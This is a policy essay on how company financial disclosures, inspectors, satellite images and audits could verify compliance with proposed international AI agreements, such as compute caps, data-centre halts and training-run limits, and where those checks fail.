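If the government classified frontier development, outsiders would probably lose information about models' capabilities first, because a developer can stop publishing test results without changing its financial accounts. Several disclosure laws would also stop applying. AB 2013 exempts models built for national security and available only to federal bodies, and the EU's AI Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military or national-security purposes.

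Large sums of money are harder to hide. Much of Northrop Grumman's work on the B-21 bomber for the US Air Force is secret, but in January 2024 the company reported a $1.56 billion charge because it expected to lose money on the first production aircraft. Investors needed to know about the loss, so the public learned something about the programme's cost, though very little about what the bomber can do. A listed AI developer doing classified work could have to make similar disclosures if its losses on that work were large enough.

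The government could hide more by buying the computing itself. At $1.50 an hour each, 200,000 H100e would cost about $2.6 billion a year. That is about 3 per cent of the US national intelligence programme's budget, which was $76.5 billion in the 2024 financial year and is published only as a single total. The chip maker would still report the revenue, but it could combine the sale with others and leave out the customer's name.

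Employees would also face criminal penalties for revealing classified information, a much stronger deterrent than a confidentiality agreement. They could still report wrongdoing to inspectors general or Congress, but the public might never hear about it.

Outsiders might notice when a developer starts withholding information. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov saw that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and correctly concluded that they were working on a bomb. A frontier developer that kept adding compute but stopped releasing models would attract similar suspicion. Silence about its training methods would be a much weaker clue, because most frontier developers already keep those secret for commercial reasons.

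## Which terms of an AI agreement outsiders could check

Published proposals for AI agreements give company disclosures a small role. They rely mainly on inspectors, whistleblowers and equipment that monitors chips, because each country would expect the others to cheat.

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that thinks superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every mental task) could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop the development of superintelligence. Countries would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and some kinds of AI research. They would also put every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents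 (H100e) in a declared building, where inspectors could monitor it.

Other researchers have mostly left the rules open and asked how to check compliance with them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways to detect unauthorised data centres and training runs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent "layers" of checks. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) assesses which kinds of agreement countries could verify, while *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) covers only research bans.

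| Proposal | Open sources | Financial intelligence | Whistleblowers | Inspectors | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (draft treaty) | Help to locate chips | Chip sellers' records | Protection from retaliation, and asylum | At declared sites, plus up to 20 short-notice visits per country a year | Cameras and sensors, later features in the chips |
| Wasil and colleagues | Satellite images | Banks flag unusual purchases | Rewards and anonymous channels | Visit data centres, chip factories and developers | Chips report their location and any misuse |
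| Baker and colleagues | A supplement | Not one of the six layers | One layer | Interviews with staff are another layer | Three layers |
| Harack and colleagues | Satellite images show the broad scale of investment | No separate role | A quick but less reliable backup | Examine the hardware | The main method |
| Scher (research bans) | Catch people who break a ban openly | Detects chip rentals and hiring | Among the best ways to find secret projects | Search warrants and resident auditors | Checks what declared chips are doing |

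*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals and found on-site inspectors in seven, whistleblower protections in five and financial intelligence in two. Financial intelligence here means a government's access to bank and payment records, which outsiders don't have. Because so few of the proposals include it, even governments may make little use of it.

### Five terms and the signs of a violation

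Four terms in the table come from these proposals, with some adjustment, and one comes from a bill in the US Congress. The delays are based on companies continuing to report every quarter.

| Term | Sign of a violation in company disclosures | When outsiders could see it | Innocent explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on a country's total compute | Chip sales exceed what the country declared | Six weeks to four and a half months after the sale | Chips in storage, scrapped or re-exported; higher prices |
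| Halt to new data centres | Building costs and new leases keep growing | Six weeks to four and a half months after the spending | Projects that began before the halt; offices and warehouses |
| Limit on one training run | Usually none, unless the developer releases a surprisingly capable model | Months after the run, or never | Better training methods |
| Duty to test before release | A new model has no test report | The day of release | Late publication; results sent privately to a regulator |
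| Ban on certain research | Research spending stays high, or staff publish banned work | Months or years later, or never | Permitted research |

### A cap on total compute

The draft treaty's nearest equivalent to a national cap is a limit on how many AI chips the world makes each year. The coalition could impose one to stop countries from stockpiling chips and then leaving the agreement to race ahead. Each country would also have to give the coalition's technical body a register of its clusters, listing the type, number and location of their chips, and update it every 90 days.

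Outsiders could compare a cap with chip makers' sales even without seeing the register. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data, which link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Another 1.12 million are attributed only to China, and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. A country could therefore exceed its cap by 200,000 chips without being noticed, but probably not by five million.

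Compliance with a national cap also depends on where the chips are, and an American company may keep many of its chips abroad. American accounting rules require companies to report the value of their long-lived assets in the United States separately from those in other countries, but the figures are in dollars and include buildings. Smugglers have also probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, according to Scher and colleagues, and that range is too wide for checking a precise limit.

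### A halt to new data centres

The draft treaty does not stop construction, and countries might need new buildings to house chips from smaller sites. The idea of a halt comes from American domestic politics. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have introduced a bill to stop new data centres until comprehensive regulations are in place, according to Food & Water Watch's *Congress*, a campaign page that supports the bill. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium on buildup of new data centers* (2026) reports that leading House Democrats also called for a national moratorium in November 2026. The backlash against data centres is mostly about energy costs and the environment, but an international agreement could also halt new data centres.

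Company accounts are better suited to checking this term than the other four. Anthropic's five planned data centres will cost about $15.2 billion for 1.43 gigawatts, or roughly $11 million a megawatt, excluding chips. Meta's Hyperion campus will cost about $27 billion. If the industry secretly kept building at this pace during a halt, several companies would have to leave tens of billions of dollars out of their accounts, and their landlords, lenders and equipment suppliers would have to hide the same projects.

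Outsiders would look at spending on long-lived assets, the value of assets under construction and, above all, leases that have not yet begun. For the first year or two of the halt, companies could truthfully say that much of their spending was to finish older projects. An agreement could prevent most of that confusion by requiring every company to publish a list of its unfinished sites on the day the halt began.

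A single violation of moderate size would still not show up in company accounts. A building for 100,000 H100s needs about 145 megawatts and would cost around $1.5 billion, a little over 1 per cent of Amazon's capital spending in 2025. Satellite images are better for finding a site like this. Koopmanschap and Barten say the images reliably show data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100 equivalents, unless someone has tried to disguise the site.

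A halt to construction would also be a poor substitute for a cap on compute. A company could increase a building's computing capacity by about 75 per cent just by replacing its H100s with GB200s, which do more computing per megawatt. Microsoft's recent shift in spending from buildings to equipment already looks a little like this. Governments might choose a halt because outsiders can check it, and then find that compute keeps growing.

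### A limit on the size of one training run

Suppose a developer secretly trains a model on 100,000 H100s for 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds. Each chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second but achieves 40 per cent of that in practice.

Operations = 100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 million ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁶

This is more than three times the 10²⁶ threshold in California's law. The same chips would exceed the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ in about seven hours.

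The run would be very hard to detect from outside. Epoch AI used OpenAI's power figures to estimate the company's capacity at the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million H100e. The run's 100,000 chips equal about a ninth of the width of that interval. At $1.50 per chip-hour, the run would cost $360 million, or about 2 per cent of OpenAI's reported cloud spending that year.

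The developer could take the chips from other work without changing its total capacity or spending, so a more precise estimate of capacity would not solve the problem.

Capacity figures can rule out a training run only if the developer has too few chips to do it. At the top of Epoch's range, OpenAI could have performed about 7.6 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days by using every chip for one model. Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would ban training runs above a fixed size, and their limits, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, are all lower than that.

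The method works better for small developers. MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in the year to September 2025. At $2 per chip-hour and 40 per cent utilisation, that would buy almost exactly 10²⁶ operations, which is California's threshold, so MiniMax could have reached it only by spending all of that money on one run. Its prospectus is therefore nearly enough to show that it stayed below the threshold that year, provided it had no free use of other chips.

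Large developers have to be checked from inside the data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting", in which the operator keeps a register of what its chips did. A checker confirms the entries, partly by repeating some of the work, until the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a banned run. This is much harder than reading invoices because the checker needs a secure data centre that both sides trust. Harack and colleagues conclude that countries can't yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort.

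### A duty to test before release

In Baker and colleagues' example of such a duty, developers would have to test whether each new frontier model made weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain, and deal with any unmanageable risk before releasing the model widely.

Outsiders could check part of this on release day by looking for the test report. A missing report might only be late, as Google's was for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An agreement could remove that excuse by requiring developers to publish the report before release. But the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows that outsiders and a developer can read the same report and disagree about whether the developer followed the rule.

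Anyone with access to a released model can also test it. If a developer reported that its model wouldn't help with biological weapons, and researchers got it to help within an afternoon, they would have good evidence that the developer's testing was inadequate, but they couldn't prove that the developer had skipped the tests.

Outsiders also have to trust that the developer tested the same version it released. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the model in a protected part of the chip during both testing and use, so that a checker could confirm the versions match without copying the weights. Current chips may not be secure enough to protect this check from a determined government. A duty that begins at release would also not cover models that a developer keeps for its own use.

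### A ban on certain research

The draft treaty would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, helps developers train models across scattered sites, or improves AI chips. Work on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

Company accounts could show whether large companies were broadly complying with the agreement. Most of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to research and development. If that continued after a ban, investors and monitors would want an explanation, though the company might truthfully say that it was working on drug discovery. The rule on chips is easier to check, because a company would struggle to sell a faster chip without telling customers how fast it is.

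Public accounts would not reveal a small secret team's spending on chips. Scher cites an analysis of the methods behind the large models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, in which about half of the innovations had needed less than the equivalent of eight H100 chips to develop. Renting eight H100s for a year at $2 an hour each costs about $140,000, less than many AI researchers earn. Testing whether an idea works at a large scale takes more chips, so a secret project would become easier to detect as it grew.

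Scher thinks open sources would work mainly against people who don't hide, such as academics who publish banned results on principle. After a ban, both law-abiding researchers and careful cheats would stop publishing, so outsiders could learn very little from a lack of publications. A better clue would be a model much more capable than its training compute could explain, though even that might come from methods discovered before the ban.

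### Can disclosures help inspectors?

Supporters of using disclosures could accept most of these limits and still argue that disclosures help inspectors decide where to look. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency already uses open-source information alongside its inspections. AI inspectors would need such information even more if they could make only a few surprise visits.

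*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) estimates how many random inspections it would take to find one of the clusters a cheat had hidden inside large American industrial sites. Better information would improve inspectors' chances. As a simpler, hypothetical example, suppose one data centre is hidden among 1,000 factories. The draft treaty allows 20 short-notice inspections per country each year, so inspectors choosing at random would have a 2 per cent chance of finding it. If accounts, building permits and power records cut the list to 100 factories, the chance would be 20 per cent.

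Public evidence could also help inspectors get permission. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would both have to approve each surprise inspection, at least until other countries joined the council that decides, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Refusing would be more embarrassing if the suspicious figures came from published accounts than if they came from a rival's spies, because the rival might not want to reveal its spies' evidence.

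The other argument for disclosures is that they deter cheating. According to *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, a rational party cheats only when:

Chance of being caught × penalty < chance of escaping × gain

Suppose a secret training run is worth $1 billion to a developer. With a $1 million penalty, the chance of being caught would have to be at least 99.9 per cent to deter it. If the penalty were a six-month sales ban that cost $30 billion, a chance of just over 3 per cent would be enough. Disclosures that raised the chance from 1 per cent to 5 per cent would make no difference in the first case but could be enough to deter the run in the second. Disclosures could therefore help deter violations of agreements with severe penalties, but they would add little deterrence under anything resembling current American state laws.

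### False assurance and closed countries

Critics can reply that disclosures make people feel safer than they should. Politicians who see clean accounts might conclude that an agreement is working and that inspectors are an unnecessary expense. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that if verifiers can't find hidden facilities, they monitor "only the compute that actors choose to show". They think nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents when a government is concealing them.

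This danger is small for a halt to construction, because clean accounts from the whole industry would be evidence that large-scale building had stopped. It is serious for a limit on single training runs, because an honest company and one breaking the limit could publish the same figures.

Disclosures also cover open countries much better than closed ones. If Microsoft doubled its data-centre leases, outsiders would know within months, but ByteDance and DeepSeek could do the same without publishing anything. Over several years, campaigners and journalists would probably find more American violations than Chinese ones, even if China was cheating more. American companies could then fairly complain that they were being punished for publishing accounts, and some might go private.

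The United States is not fully open either, since it has withheld its framework for testing models. The imbalance has one useful effect, which is that China would have more confidence that American companies were complying, and so more reason to stay in the agreement. But Washington would need something in return. The draft treaty gives both countries the same registers and the same limit of 20 surprise inspections. An agreement could instead allow more inspections in countries whose developers publish less, which would also encourage those countries to make their developers publish more.

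Harack and colleagues take the reasonable middle position that methods needing no cooperation, such as satellite images and intelligence, can show the broad scale of a country's investment in compute and power, and make false declarations riskier. Company accounts can do the same for countries where companies publish them. Inspectors should use the accounts to help choose targets, but should never cancel an inspection because a search of the accounts found nothing.

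### An audited statement of compute

Governments could make disclosures more useful by changing what companies have to report. The most ambitious change would be to require an audited statement of how many chips of each type a developer owned and rented, and how many hours those chips spent on training, other research and serving customers.

An auditor could compare the totals with invoices and usage records and would probably get within a few per cent of the true figure, whereas Epoch's range for OpenAI extends more than 25 per cent either side of its central estimate. This would make a cap on total compute much easier to check. Both the owner of a chip and the company renting it should report it, labelled as owned or rented, so that outsiders could match the two figures without counting the chip twice.

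Checking how a company divides its compute between uses would need a much stricter audit. OpenAI's estimated 1.74 million H100e provide about 15 billion chip-hours a year. If the auditor tolerated an error of 5 per cent, 760 million hours could be in the wrong category, more than three times the 240 million that the secret run described earlier took. To rule out a run of 10²⁶ operations, which takes about 70 million hours, the auditor would have to account for all but about 0.5 per cent of the total. That precision is closer to the compute accounting that Scher and Thiergart describe than to an ordinary audit.

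### Reporting by site

Companies could also report the capacity of each large data centre. Epoch has identified the sites of only about 15 per cent of the world's AI chips, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. With a list of sites, outsiders could compare each company's figures with satellite images, building permits and power connections, and work out how much compute was in each country.

A threshold of 10,000 H100e would be sensible, since that is roughly the smallest site satellites can reliably find. Companies would object that a public list helps thieves and saboteurs. That concern is fair for floor plans and security arrangements, but less so for the existence of a building that uses as much electricity as a town. The draft treaty suggests a more cautious first step, in which the United States and China would confidentially tell each other the locations and capacities of their data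 centres.

Site reports would become less useful if developers got better at training one model across many small data centres. For this reason, Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips from the factory onwards and treat the search for data centres as a secondary check.

### Named customers

Governments could replace the current 10 per cent rule, which lets customers stay anonymous, with one that makes suppliers name every AI customer that spends more than a fixed sum. If the threshold were $1 billion a year in chips or computing, that would be enough to rent about 76,000 H100e for a year at $1.50 an hour. This rule would have made SpaceX name Anthropic and Microsoft name OpenAI.

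Requiring chip suppliers to report their sales to large customers would probably achieve the most for the effort involved. Suppliers already know who their large customers are, and under a cap they would have less reason than developers to understate the figures. They could keep unit prices secret, which is what rivals most want to know. Buyers could most obviously get around the rule by splitting an order between shell companies, which Wasil and colleagues list as a way to evade financial monitoring, so suppliers would have to name the company that ultimately uses the chips.

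The 2015 nuclear deal required Iran to tell an oversight body about a wide range of purchases that could be relevant to a nuclear programme, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. A similar requirement for AI chips would cover buyers who never publish accounts, but the records might be open only to inspectors or governments.

### A duty to report large training runs

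Only a rule about training runs would directly address the hidden run. Under the draft treaty, a developer would report any run above 10²² operations before starting it, and hand over the training code and data for review. The EU already requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing 10²⁵ operations, or of learning that they will. A public version of these reports could give only the developer's name, the start date and the rough size of the run, perhaps after a delay to protect the developer's release plans.

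Outsiders still couldn't see an unreported training run, but the developer would have to break a clear legal duty to hide it, and its employees would know it had. Scher suggests that several staff from different divisions regularly sign statements that their company is not doing banned research, modelled on the certificates that chief executives sign for financial reports. Similar statements could work for training runs. He thinks such statements are cheap but would fail against a highly competent adversary, which seems right. They would be more useful against a company where a few executives wanted to cheat and most of the staff did not.

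Better training methods would make the duty harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability drops to a third each year. Reaching 10²⁶ operations in 100 days takes about 29,000 H100s today. After three years at that rate, about 1,100 could train an equally capable model, and satellites could not reliably find a site that small.

All four duties should depend on how much compute a company uses, so that a developer couldn't avoid them by staying private. Making them work in China would be harder, but there is a partial precedent. In 2022 American inspectors gained full access to the auditors of Chinese companies listed in the United States, after Congress threatened to force those companies off American exchanges. The threat worked because the companies wanted American investors' money. ByteDance and DeepSeek aren't listed in the United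 States, so the American government would have to offer China something instead, most likely the same access to American developers.
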